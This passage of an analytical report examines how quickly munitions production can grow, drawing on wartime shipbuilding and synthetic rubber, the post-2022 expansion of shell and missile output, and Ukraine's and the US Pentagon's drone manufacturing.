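That conclusion went too far. Thompson had attributed all the improvement on the first 20 ships to the unfinished yard, although workers were surely learning something on them, and the estimates of usable equipment involved some admitted guesswork. Equipment and cumulative output also rose closely together at Calship, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. In the published version of the paper, Thompson (2001) made the more modest claim that including the new equipment data changes estimates of learning. Forecasts that apply a wartime learning curve to a new factory therefore call for caution, because some of the improvement on that curve probably came from machines that had to be paid for, built and installed.

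Some of the speed came from worse work. In January 1943 a tanker at an Oregon dock split almost in two in calm water, one day after completion. Investigators found defective welds. Bonus pay for fast work had led some welders to fill joints with loose pieces of metal and weld over the top. Fractures appeared in 63 of Calship's 306 standard Liberty ships, 19 of them serious enough to endanger the ship. Thompson estimated that the risk of a fracture rose from almost nothing to nearly a third as direct labour per ship fell from 1.25 million hours to 350,000, until design changes in spring 1943 reduced the risk to about a tenth.

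Lower quality, however, accounts for little of the gain in productivity. The expected loss from fractures never exceeded the equivalent of 3% of the labour needed to build the first ship. The American Bureau of Shipping, which coordinated inspections, had told yards in early 1942 that early completion mattered more than full durability. That choice was defensible given how many ships Britain was losing, but it would be much less defensible for a missile that has to work the first time.

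### Synthetic rubber

Aircraft manufacturing and shipbuilding were existing industries that grew, but synthetic rubber was nearly a new one. When Japan overran Singapore in February 1942 and then most of South-East Asia, the United States lost 97% of its natural rubber supply. Output of the main synthetic substitute was 3,721 tons that year, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center. It rose to 182,259 tons in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945.

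Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, is much less admiring of the synthetic rubber programme than most historians. Manufacturers already knew how to make the rubber by combining three parts of a gas called butadiene with one part of styrene. Styrene was already on sale, but nobody made butadiene in quantity. Standard Oil of New Jersey had a plan ready by November 1940, but in February 1941 Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, cancelled it as a waste of money. He soon agreed to a few small demonstration plants, but not to any butadiene production. Construction had not begun on any butadiene plant when the United States entered the war, and the first was not finished until April 1943.

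The choice of process also caused delays. Standard Oil wanted to make butadiene from petroleum, which was likely to be cheaper in the long run but required an untested method and complicated plants. Officials later allowed some plants to use alcohol instead. The three big alcohol plants all opened in 1943 and produced far more than their rated capacity, while the three largest petroleum plants didn't start until 1944 and fell short of theirs. Alcohol supplied about three-quarters of all butadiene up to June 1944. It was the better choice for wartime despite being the worse one for the long run, and an AI system asked for the most efficient design could easily make Standard Oil's mistake.

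Even so, the rubber programme had its own design freeze, a "no-more-changes-in-technology policy" that Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* credits with settling the programme in the summer of 1942. The freeze allowed construction to go ahead, but it couldn't recover the lost year. Field estimates that shortages of rubber, landing craft and other supplies made a successful invasion of France in 1943 nearly impossible. Most synthetic rubber products also still needed some natural rubber mixed in, and the country nearly ran out of natural rubber in 1944. By Field's reckoning, the programme cost a little over $2 billion to build and run, while buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million.

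### What would be different now?

The United States began converting its industry after a decade of depression. Many aircraft plants ran little more than one shift a day in 1938 and had plenty of people to hire. The aircraft industry grew from fewer than 100,000 workers in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944). Alcohol for making synthetic rubber was also cheap because farmers had built up huge crop surpluses during the 1930s. A country near full employment would have to take workers and machines away from making other things people wanted.

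The weapons were also easier to make. A B-24 had more than 300,000 rivets, but a manufacturer could divide the work into small tasks and teach each one to somebody who had never worked in a factory. Work on a missile like Conventional Prompt Strike takes much longer to learn. Cheap drones are more like the wartime weapons in this respect, and a modern mobilisation could probably expand production of them fastest.

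The car industry gave the United States additional factories and managers for war production. Car makers such as Buick, Ford and Packard built about 346,000 of the 802,161 aircraft engines the country produced during the war, all to other companies' designs. Aircraft engines of the 1940s were similar to car engines, but more demanding. Car plants make nothing similar to a rocket motor or a missile's seeker, though electric motors and batteries for drones may be similar to parts they make.

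Finally, the government could decide who got what. It stopped much civilian production, including cars, and from 1943 it allocated steel, copper and aluminium under the Controlled Materials Plan. Before the plan, manufacturers had hoarded aluminium that others needed, and the Navy was still using it in soda fountains in January 1942. A modern government could take similar powers, and AI might help it allocate materials much better than clerks could in 1943. But voters and companies probably wouldn't accept those powers unless the country was at war or very close to it. The United States also had most of four years to prepare, from the first British orders to Pearl Harbor, while other countries did the fighting.

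## How much have shell and missile output grown since 2022, and what limited them?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Europe tried to raise ammunition output without converting their civilian economies. They already had finished designs for nearly everything they wanted to build, so their experience is a good guide to how long production takes once a design is finished.

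The 155 mm shell, the standard howitzer ammunition of NATO armies, should have been one of the easier munitions to produce in larger numbers. American factories made about 14,000 a month before the invasion of Ukraine, and the Pentagon wanted 100,000 a month by October 2025. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) found that output had reached only 36,000 a month by March 2026, according to Army Times (2026). That growth implies a doubling time of about three years, compared with seven months for American aircraft production in 1940 and 1941. The Army had spent $4.5 billion on 155 mm production by September 2025, according to Vandiver in Stars and Stripes.

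(Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, gave a higher figure of 56,000 a month in February 2026, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Ingraham may have been describing capacity, not the actual rate.)

### Shell bodies and the Mesquite plant

Factories make a shell in two stages. A metal parts plant forges the hollow steel body, and another plant fills it with explosive and finishes the round. The slower stage limits output, and the inspector general identified the metal bodies as the limit. In March 2026, only one of the four body plants, Wilkes-Barre in Pennsylvania, was meeting its goal, at 21,000 a month, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal*. Scranton, also in Pennsylvania, made 15,000 against a goal of 35,000 because of problems upgrading its equipment. Ingersoll in Canada made about 10,000 against a goal of 15,000. Mesquite, a new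 plant in Texas, made none of its planned 30,000.

Together the plants made about 46,000 shell bodies a month, 55,000 fewer than planned. Filling was probably behind as well, since the Army finished only 36,000 rounds. TWZ quotes the inspector general's finding that the Army had also missed its filling goal.

Mesquite was the largest failure. In 2022 the contractor, General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, proposed adapting production lines for the M107, a shell that dates from 1958, to make bodies for the newer M795, which is slightly heavier and longer. The Army accepted because the M107 machinery was already available and officials expected adapting it to be faster than obtaining new M795 lines. They knew that nobody had shown the machinery could meet American specifications.

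The company began missing milestones within seven months of the contract. When the plant opened in May 2024, the Army praised its automation and its ability to switch between parts from 60 mm to 155 mm with little changeover. By March 2026, the Army had spent $469 million on the Mesquite plant, which had produced no shell bodies that met the contract's requirements.

The inspector general redacted the technical details, so outsiders don't know which part of the process failed. The plant was highly automated, but that didn't solve the problem, because automation makes a working process faster and cheaper, and Mesquite never had one for the M795.

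In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that General Dynamics would put $200 million of its own money into the Mesquite plant and replace the machinery, which had come from the Turkish firm Repkon. The Army now expects the plant to make 20,000 shell bodies a month, mainly for foreign buyers, and wants other suppliers to provide another 9,000 by December 2028. The inspector general pointed out that the plant had not produced anything and that the Army had not explained how it would reach 20,000.

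The filling stage looks less constrained. The Army is modernising its Iowa plant and adding new ones in Kansas and Arkansas, and it expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. In August 2025 it awarded a $635 million contract for a new artillery complex in Iowa (Chambers, 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). But the three older body plants were due to reach a combined capacity of only 71,000 a month by September 2026. Even if Mesquite adds its 20,000, the filling plants would receive 91,000 bodies a month, leaving about a third of their capacity unused. The extra suppliers bring the total to 100,000, more than three years after the original deadline.

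### European and Russian output

The table below gives annual figures, with the American monthly rates multiplied by 12.

| Producer | Earlier output | Latest estimate | What the latest estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 168,000 (before the invasion) | 432,000 (March 2026 rate) | 155 mm shells |
| Europe | 300,000–400,000 (2022) | about 2 million | Artillery shells; possibly capacity, not output |
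| Russia | 400,000 (2021, all types) | 7 million (2025) | Shells, mortar rounds and rockets, of which 3.4 million are howitzer shells |

The European starting figure comes from a European Court of Auditors review, which Marinescu summarised in *ECA warns*. The figure of 2 million is less certain. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte said in August 2025 that Europe's annual *capacity* was six times higher than two years before and would reach 2 million rounds by the end of the year, according to Ukrinform's *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold*. EU defence commissioner Andrius Kubilius later said that Europe actually produces more than 2 million shells a year, according to Censor.NET's *EU produces more than 2 million shells per year*. But a Polish newspaper expected Europe to reach 2 million 155 mm shells only in 2027, according to Polskie Radio's *Europe’s 155mm shell output seen hitting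 2 million in 2027* (2025). Rutte and Kubilius may have been counting other calibres as well.

In 2024 a group of investigative journalists concluded that the European Commission was greatly overstating Europe's production capacity (Brussels Signal, 2024). Deliveries in late 2026 still trailed announced capacity by a wide margin, according to Großwald's plant-by-plant tracker, *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026).

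The German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall is an example of how such a gap can arise. Its new plant at Unterlüß began test production about 15 months after the groundbreaking (Fiorenza, *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß*), about as quickly as Mesquite, which opened 18 months after its contract. Rheinmetall's chief executive expected Unterlüß to make 25,000 shells in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027.

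The plant did not ship its first shells for Ukraine until July 2026, more than a year after test production started. They numbered in the low tens of thousands. In November, Rheinmetall lowered its sales forecast, partly because it expected customers to take longer to accept finished artillery ammunition. The company had planned to make 1.5 million shells a year across all its plants by 2027, but has since moved that date to 2030 (Rheinmetall, 2026).

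Russia has expanded fastest. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* puts Russian output in 2025 at about 7 million rounds. Defense News (2026) gives the service's figure for 2021 as 400,000, so output grew about seventeenfold in four years, doubling roughly once a year. Growth had slowed by 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia ramps up shell production in preparation for next war* (2026) gives the 2024 total as 4.5 million, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months from 2024 to 2025.

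These estimates come from one intelligence service, which gives no margin of error. The total also includes mortar rounds, tank ammunition and rockets, so the 3.4 million howitzer shells are the better comparison with Western 155 mm output. On that measure, Russia makes about eight times as many shells as the United States. It probably makes more than the United States and Europe combined, even if Europe does produce 2 million.

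Russia began with advantages its rivals lacked. Much of its early growth came from restarting idle plants, while later growth depended mainly on new investment. The state also owns most of the supply chain and subsidises firms that sell at a loss. An older 152 mm shell costs the Russian government about €1,050, several times less than a similar Western one.

Even this wasn't enough for the war in Ukraine. Russia had up to 20 million rounds in storage before the invasion and fired most of them in the first two years. It has since imported an estimated 5 to 7 million from Iran and North Korea. By Ukrainian assessments, North Korean ammunition made up roughly half of what Russian artillery fired in Ukraine in the second half of 2025.

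### Four missiles compared

Missiles are harder to make than shells, but the most advanced American missiles were not the slowest to grow in output. In *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (2025), Bryce Loidolt of the US National Defense University examined why by comparing four guided weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine: the shoulder-fired Stinger (against aircraft) and Javelin (against tanks), the GMLRS artillery rocket, and the PAC-3 MSE interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system. The US Army manages all four, so differences between the services can't explain the results. Loidolt compared Army data on purchases and production rates since 2002 with the changes in output after the invasion.

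| Weapon | Orders before the invasion | Change in output, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | No US purchases for 18 years | Still waiting for replacement missiles |
| Javelin | Barely enough to keep the line going | Up 14% |
| GMLRS | More than 26,000 by the US Army and foreign partners, 2017–2021 | Up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE | More than 1,000 by the US Army, 2015–2021 | Up more than 100% |

Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis explain these differences better than money provided afterward. The Stinger is the clearest example of late funding that did not bring quick deliveries. The Pentagon received extra funds on 1 May 2022 and ordered replacement missiles within 20 days. But suppliers no longer made some parts of the seeker, which guides the missile to its target, so engineers had to redesign those parts. Workers assemble the Stinger by hand, and most of those who knew how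 had retired. The Pentagon and the manufacturer at first thought production could resume in 2023, then put off the first deliveries until at least mid-2026.

Javelin's manufacturer wanted to double output, and the Pentagon spent $78 million on expanding production. But shortages of rocket motors, workers and test equipment limited the increase. The 14% rise may be an overestimate, since Army data show that the line's maximum production rate fell after 2022.

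GMLRS did better because regular orders had given its managers a reason to deal with problems early. They had bought a lifetime supply of some chips and had begun setting up a second supplier of rocket motors. (Loidolt gives the 2024 rate as 14,000 a month. This is almost certainly a slip for 14,000 a year, given that customers had ordered only 26,000 in five years.)

The PAC-3 MSE is the best evidence for Loidolt's explanation. An expansion of its factory began in 2019 and finished in late 2022, and the manufacturer had already planned to reach 500 missiles a year. Ukraine funding can't have caused the expansion or the plan. But the Pentagon spent $755 million of that funding on PAC-3 MSE missiles and related investments, and some of that money may have helped the rate reach 550 ahead of schedule.

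Four weapons can't prove a general rule, and Loidolt acknowledges that they aren't a random sample. Age could also explain part of the pattern. The Stinger entered service in 1981 and the PAC-3 MSE in 2015, so the Stinger was bound to have more obsolete parts. The comparison ends in 2024, too soon for most of the factories that Congress funded in 2022 and 2023 to have made any difference. Spending after a crisis can also raise output, though slowly, as it did for the 155 mm shell.

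A missile that AI designed during a crisis would have no obsolete parts, but it would otherwise start in an even worse position than the Stinger, with no production line, no regular suppliers and no workers who had built one before.

### Stocks after the Iran war

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 before it had rebuilt its stocks. It had kept them small for decades. After the Cold War, American planners expected short regional wars, and manufacturers built factories for efficient peacetime output with little room to surge, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a Washington think tank.)

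It is hard to say exactly how many missiles were used in the Iran war because US Central Command released only limited information. POGO, an American watchdog group, compiled an estimate from military releases and open sources. CSIS calculated that stocks would take up to three years to return to pre-war levels, and that Tomahawk cruise missile stocks might not recover until 2030, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Analysis Finds Iran War Significantly Depleted Munition Storage* (2026). CSIS thought the remaining stocks were still large enough to deter China. The White House denied that there would be a shortage.

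Recovery times range from 12 months to four or five years depending on the weapon, CSIS analyst Mark Cancian told Federal News Network (2026). He said manufacturers can get some of the increase in output from their existing plants but need new ones to reach really high rates.

### From targets to deliveries

The Pentagon has responded with much larger targets. In 2026 it began signing *framework agreements*, multi-year understandings with manufacturers about future output. They are meant to make companies confident enough to build factories, though they are not contracts and come with no money. The table uses figures from CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* for Tomahawk and two interceptors, PAC-3 MSE and THAAD, which defends against ballistic missiles.

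| | PAC-3 MSE | THAAD | Tomahawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual capacity at the time of the agreement | about 600 | 96 | not given |
| Target for annual output | 2,000 by 2030 | 400 | more than 1,000 |
| Missiles in the 2026 budget request | 341 | 37 | 57 |
| Missiles in the 2027 budget request | 3,203 | 857 | 1,049 |
| Contract announced in 2026 | up to $58.6 billion | up to $35 billion | $22.9 billion |

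Only the top row shows what factories could already produce. The 2027 request for PAC-3 MSE interceptors would take more than five years to fill at 600 a year, and the THAAD request would take almost nine years at 96 a year. Even if Congress funded every missile immediately, most of the money could not be used until new factories were built.

Congress may not pay for all the PAC-3 MSE interceptors in the request. About 92% of them depend on a separate budget bill, and in the summer of 2026 it was still unclear whether that bill would pass. Barely a third of the Army's planned munitions spending was in the regular budget, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Defense Appropriators See ‘Risk’ With Army’s Reconciliation Plan*.

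The contracts are a firmer commitment than the agreements, though the largest ones let work start before the two sides have settled the price. Lockheed Martin, which makes both interceptors, has also committed over $9 billion to new capacity. Capital spending at the publicly traded firms with framework agreements was 31% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although some of that went to civilian products.

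CSIS puts the manufacturing lead time for these advanced missiles at 25 to 51 months, so the first missiles from a Pentagon order placed in December 2026 would arrive between January 2029 and March 2031. Foreign customers will take some of the output, so American stocks will grow more slowly than production.

Nobody at the Pentagon is responsible for matching munitions production and funding to the number of weapons the forces need, and GAO's *DOD Munitions* (November 2026) found no overall plan for doing so. The increase in 155 mm production, for example, was a response to shortages that aid to allies had worsened, rather than to the Pentagon's total requirement. GAO warned that the services could overinvest in some munitions while remaining short of others. It also found that the Pentagon wasn't regularly checking its central munitions data against the services' own inventories. Pentagon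 officials largely agreed with GAO's recommendations, according to *The military lacks an ‘overarching plan’ to improve munition stockpiles* (Lawrence, 2026).

### Low-cost cruise missiles

The Pentagon is also trying to buy missiles that are easier to make. The Air Force plans to request more than 27,000 air-launched cruise missiles over five years under its Family of Affordable Mass Missiles programme. Under a separate programme for low-cost missiles in containers, manufacturers are to deliver about 10,000 ground-launched missiles by the start of 2030. CSIS expects the share of guided munitions in the budget request that cost less than $600,000 each to rise from about 49% in 2027 to over 70% by 2031.

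These programmes are meant to deliver missiles much sooner. Anduril, an American defence technology company, signed its agreement for a ground-launched missile in May 2026 and expects to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. A Tomahawk takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. CSIS argues that the older missiles are slow to build because their designers put performance ahead of ease of production.

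But the numbers for the cheap missiles are so far only requests and agreements. The new manufacturers still need to expand their factories and find enough parts, and the Pentagon has to test the missiles thoroughly. Cheap cruise missiles also can't replace Patriot interceptors, though the services are running separate programmes for interceptors that would cost less than $1 million each.

### What AI could have eased

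Faster paperwork would have saved little time, because the Pentagon ordered new Stingers in less than three weeks and then faced a wait of about four years. AI could have helped more with the work that followed, such as redesigning the obsolete seeker parts. It could also have warned years earlier that suppliers were about to stop making those parts.

AI might help even more with tracing suppliers. A 2010s study of 35 important munitions, cited by Loidolt, found that 98% of the critical components from lower-level suppliers had only one source. The Pentagon often knows little about those suppliers, some of which are abroad. An AI system with access to company records could find many of the weak points and help match production to requirements, as GAO recommends.

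Mesquite is a less promising case for AI. A good simulation of the forging process might have shown that the M107 machinery wouldn't work, but officials knew the plan was risky and chose it because they had no quicker way to get new lines. Better advice might have led them to order machinery made for the M795 in 2022, which would still have taken time to build and install.

Welders and machinists need years to learn their trades, and the Pentagon takes years to test and certify a new supplier of key components, according to *Arsenal of Procrastination*, a report by JINSA, a think tank that wants much larger munitions production. AI could shorten the teaching and the planning, but not the practice on real machines or the physical tests.

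The remaining causes are physical. Equipment problems at Mesquite and Scranton accounted for 50,000 of the monthly shortfall of 55,000 shell bodies in March 2026. Missile makers need new assembly plants, test equipment, and more explosives and rocket motors. Companies have been reluctant to pay for spare capacity because the Pentagon used to offer short contracts that it might not renew, as officials acknowledged in the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*. Congress and the Pentagon could fix that by committing to steady orders, but they would have to do so years before they needed the missiles.

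## How did drone production grow to millions a year?

While the United States and Europe struggled to make more shells, Ukraine built a drone industry from almost nothing. Most of its drones are FPV (first-person view) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, often straight into the target. The table gives a figure for each year, but they don't all measure the same thing.

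| Year | Drones | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 | Recorded production |
| 2023 | 600,000 | Small drones produced |
| 2024 | 1.7–2.2 million | Production, by two different counts |
| 2025 | 3 million | FPV drones delivered to the armed forces |
| 2026 | 10 million | Annual production, as stated by the president in July |

The 2022 figure and the lower 2024 figure come from the research group StateWatch, as Interfax-Ukraine (2025) reported. These figures exclude drones that charities, military units and city councils ordered, so they probably miss much of the early production. The 2023 figure and the higher 2024 figure come from the Georgetown Security Studies Review, which puts FPV production alone at a few thousand in 2022.

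According to the Georgetown numbers, the doubling time for drone output was a little over six months between 2023 and 2024. If Ukraine makes 10 million drones in 2026, the doubling time will have averaged about 11 months since 2024. That is longer than before, but much shorter than the roughly three years for American 155 mm shells.

President Volodymyr Zelensky gave the figure of 10 million drones in a speech on 15 July 2026. He recalled the scepticism that met his first plan for a million drones a year and said that 20 million would come next. The increase to 20 million depends on foreign support, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). A month earlier, Zelensky had forecast 10 million for the whole of 2026, according to Kostenko (2026) on the Ukrainian site DSnews. The plan in January had been 7 million, according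 to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026).

### Capacity, contracts and deliveries

Ukraine's factories could apparently have made many more drones in 2025 than the armed forces received. More than 160 companies make FPV drones, with a combined capacity of over 8 million a year, according to *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) by Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council. The armed forces received 3 million in 2025, almost two and a half times as many as in 2024 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). Manufacturers may have overstated their capacity, and some of it may have opened late in the year. Even so, money seems to have limited production more than factory capacity did, which would explain why Zelensky ties the next doubling to foreign support.

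Contracts also run ahead of deliveries. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Ministry of Defence has supplied 1 million FPV drones*, 2025), the procurement agency had ordered more than 2 million FPV drones for 2025, and just over 1 million had arrived by July. The agency received 2.4 million over the whole year, so deliveries rose from roughly 145,000 a month up to July to about 280,000 a month afterwards.

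In October 2026 the ministry announced that the agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones so far that year as in the same months of 2025, and had received almost 3.7 times as many, a rise of almost 270%. Powers (2026) covers the announcement in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, but the headline gives the wrong percentage and refers to production instead of deliveries.

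Based on the monthly rates for 2025, the agency had probably received about 1.7 million FPV drones by early October of that year. Applying the ministry's multiple of 3.7 gives around 6 million for the same part of 2026, or 8 million over a full year. This estimate is rough because the multiple covers all drones, not just FPVs. Allowing for some purchases outside the agency, Zelensky's claim of 10 million is plausible.

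Spending has grown more slowly. The agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias (about $8 billion) in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). Either the average drone has become much cheaper or the agency placed many of its orders after June.

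### Long-range drones and Russian output

Long-range drones, which Ukraine uses against refineries and other targets deep inside Russia, are a tiny part of the total. Zelensky said in late August that Ukraine was averaging 300 a day and aimed for 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, Ukraine would make about 110,000 a year, around 1% of its claimed drone output.

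Militarnyi takes the 300 as production, although Zelensky's words could equally describe launches. In April the French analyst Clément Molin separately estimated, from Russian and Ukrainian military statements, that Ukraine was launching an average of 237 drones a day into Russia. The two numbers are close enough to suggest that Ukraine fires most of its long-range drones soon after making them.

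Russia's output is much harder to estimate. Ukraine and Russia now each make FPV drones on a huge scale, and Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, puts their annual output at "many millions" without giving Russia's share. Russia also builds the long-range Shahed in large numbers, and by August 2026 it was using a jet-powered version more often. But we can't infer a production rate from that increase, because the drones could have come from stock. This evidence isn't enough to determine which country makes more drones of either type.

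### Small workshops and commercial parts

An FPV drone is built mostly from ready-made parts. It has a frame, electric motors with propellers, a battery, speed controllers that feed power to the motors, a small flight computer, a camera and a radio. Workers bolt and solder these together, load the software, test the drone and add an explosive charge. They don't need a forge or steel dies, and a new workshop can start with benches, hand tools and a supply of parts.

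If one worker can assemble five drones a day, or 1,250 over 250 working days, then 8 million drones a year would take 6,400 assemblers, an average of 40 for each of Ukraine's 160 FPV makers. The real industry surely has some large firms and many small ones, and it also needs engineers, testers and buyers. But on this estimate, final assembly requires little labour. By comparison, the American aircraft industry needed about 2.1 million workers at its peak in 1943.

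Growth came largely from new firms. Ukraine's aircraft sector, where drones account for almost all the recent growth, gained 41 new companies in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, according to OSW, a Polish research centre. Another 107 registered in the first four months of 2025. Many small sites are presumably harder for Russia to bomb than a few big factories.

The government made drone production a good business to enter. Ukrainian drone makers together lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in 2022, then earned a net profit of over 4.6 billion in 2023 and over 13.8 billion in 2024. OSW (2025) attributes the turnaround to state grants, ministry orders, partnerships with volunteer organisations and the growing skill of local engineers. American missile makers, by contrast, had for years received small orders that the Pentagon might not renew.

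Ukraine's drone production could grow so fast partly because the country didn't have to build the industry that makes the parts. Its drone makers, like Russia's, rely on cheap Chinese components that factories were already making in huge numbers for civilian buyers. The ministry says 95% of the drones it buys are Ukrainian-made, but this mainly describes where they are assembled. The doubling times show how quickly assembly can grow when the parts are already on sale. They would be a poor guide to how quickly production could grow for a weapon whose parts need new factories.

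### Feedback from the front

Ukrainian combat units can choose many of their own drones on DOT-Chain Defence, a state-run online marketplace. The units spend budget funds there, and the procurement agency handles the contracts, payments and transport. Drones already in stock reach units in nine days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). A maker whose drones fail can lose its customers within weeks. The ministry says in *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* that the marketplace has strengthened competition and given firms a reason to improve their products.

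The marketplace was still small in 2025. About 200,000 drones reached the military through it, compared with the 2.4 million FPV drones the agency supplied, mostly under direct contracts with manufacturers. The marketplace therefore can't explain most of the growth up to then, although units and manufacturers could talk to each other without it.

Drone makers can change a design quickly because they buy their parts. If Russian jamming blocks a drone's radio frequency, the maker can order a different radio, alter the mount, change the settings and test the drone with a unit at the front. This might take a few weeks if the new radio is in stock. Unlike Willow Run, the maker has no steel dies to remake, and software changes don't require new parts.

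Drones are also cheap enough to test physically in large numbers. Running the 45-shot reliability test described earlier on one design from each of 160 makers would take 7,200 drones. Repeating the tests every month would use about 86,000 a year, roughly 1% of the industry's capacity. AI-generated drone designs could go through many rounds of testing in the time it takes to prepare for one Conventional Prompt Strike flight.

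An army can also accept many more failures from a cheap weapon. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and they succeed in more than 60% of their missions, according to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). One charity pays less than $2,000 for each interceptor it funds. At that price and success rate, a successful interception uses about $3,300 worth of drones. Launching another drone when one fails may therefore make more sense than spending another year improving the design.

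Having so many makers and versions creates costs of its own:

- Reliability: a change of supplier can bring in a fault that nobody notices until the drones reach the front, and experience with one version may not apply to the next.
- Training: a pilot who knows one drone may need practice with the controls, video link or guidance software of another.
- Repair: each model may need its own batteries, chargers and spare parts, and a unit has to fix the drones that don't work out of the box.

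Ukraine can probably manage these drawbacks because its units use so many drones and get constant practice. A peacetime army that stores drones for years would have more difficulty, because it would have to keep track of many versions, and some of the radios and software would be out of date before anyone used them.

### The American attempt

The United States is testing whether this model works elsewhere. The Pentagon launched its Drone Dominance Program in December 2025 to create a domestic industry for small attack drones. CSIS gives a budget of $1.1 billion and a target of about 340,000 drones by the end of 2027, or roughly $3,200 each on average. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) gives a lower target of more than 200,000. The department expects the price to fall from $5,000 to about $3,000 as orders grow.

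The programme copies some of Ukraine's methods. Companies bring finished drones to a competition called a Gauntlet, where military operators fly them. The Pentagon then orders more drones from the firms that score higher. The first Gauntlet ran at Fort Benning in Georgia from 18 February to early March 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). Twenty-five companies took part, and 11 qualified for orders.

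The results so far are disappointing compared with Ukraine's speed. Owen West, who heads the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, had told the Senate that the first order would be for 30,000 drones and cost about $150 million. By June the Pentagon had ordered only 20,000, according to figures from the programme's website cited in Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). Companies had shipped 2,960, and the military had accepted 1,040.

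By 25 August the order had grown to 22,320 drones and companies had delivered 13,440. The 11 companies were supposed to deliver everything within four and a half months, but after more than five months only three had finished. Inspectors had not yet accepted any drones from three companies, including one that had delivered its full order. At its average rate for 2025, Ukraine's army received 13,440 FPV drones in less than two days.

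Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from using the Chinese components that Ukraine and Russia rely on, and American and European suppliers don't yet make enough motors, batteries, speed controllers and chips to replace them. Officials knew this beforehand and hoped that large orders would persuade suppliers to expand. Assembly seems to have transferred to the United States fairly well. Neros, a California company founded by drone racers in 2023, delivered all 2,400 of its drones and won a bonus order for 2,000 more. But the United States is trying to build a parts industry at the same time, which Ukraine didn't have to do.

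American designs have improved quickly. Only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet reached 10 km. At the second, held at Fort Carson in Colorado about six months later, all 11 models in the long-distance tests reached 15 km (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because a qualifying round had already removed many weaker entries from the second group. Neros's winning drone can also fly itself to a target the operator has chosen, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link.

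The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones after the second Gauntlet, including 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy, according to *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026). To reach 340,000 by the end of 2027, companies would have to deliver about 20,000 a month from late August 2026 onward, roughly eight times their previous average. The last competition is due in autumn 2027, and if its winners get five months to deliver, as the first winners did, some of their drones will arrive in 2028, after the deadline. The target of 200,000 looks more realistic, but reaching it would still require a large increase in the supply of parts.

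### What small drones can't replace

Most of these drones are very small. Drones in the American military's smallest class, which includes FPV drones, weigh less than 20 pounds, according to the opening statement at a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing, while a single 155 mm shell weighs around 100 pounds. A range of 15 km is enough to attack soldiers and vehicles near a front line, and Ukraine has planned a "kill zone" of about that depth in which drones would stop all enemy activity. But the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, so such drones couldn't cross it unless a ship or aircraft carried them most of the way.

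Counting drones is a poor way to measure military power. Long-range drones make up only about 1% of Ukraine's drone output, yet they have done damage that millions of FPV drones could not. By the end of August 2026, after repeated strikes on its refineries, Russia was producing about 80,000 tonnes of petrol a day, while domestic demand was 115,000 tonnes.

Ukraine's success with drones has not given it an equally fast way to make air-defence missiles. In July 2026 Zelensky said Ukraine needed European partners to build a system against ballistic missiles quickly, because they already produced things that Ukraine did not. He was looking to eight countries for help, according to the Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews, and analysts warned a working battery was still months away.

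## How quickly could new factories and robots be built with today's methods?

Ukrainian drone makers could start in small workshops because factories elsewhere already made the parts. Most other weapons need purpose-built factories, as do the robots that might one day work in those factories. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how fast robot output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Demand would be almost unlimited, and funding would no longer limit manufacturers.

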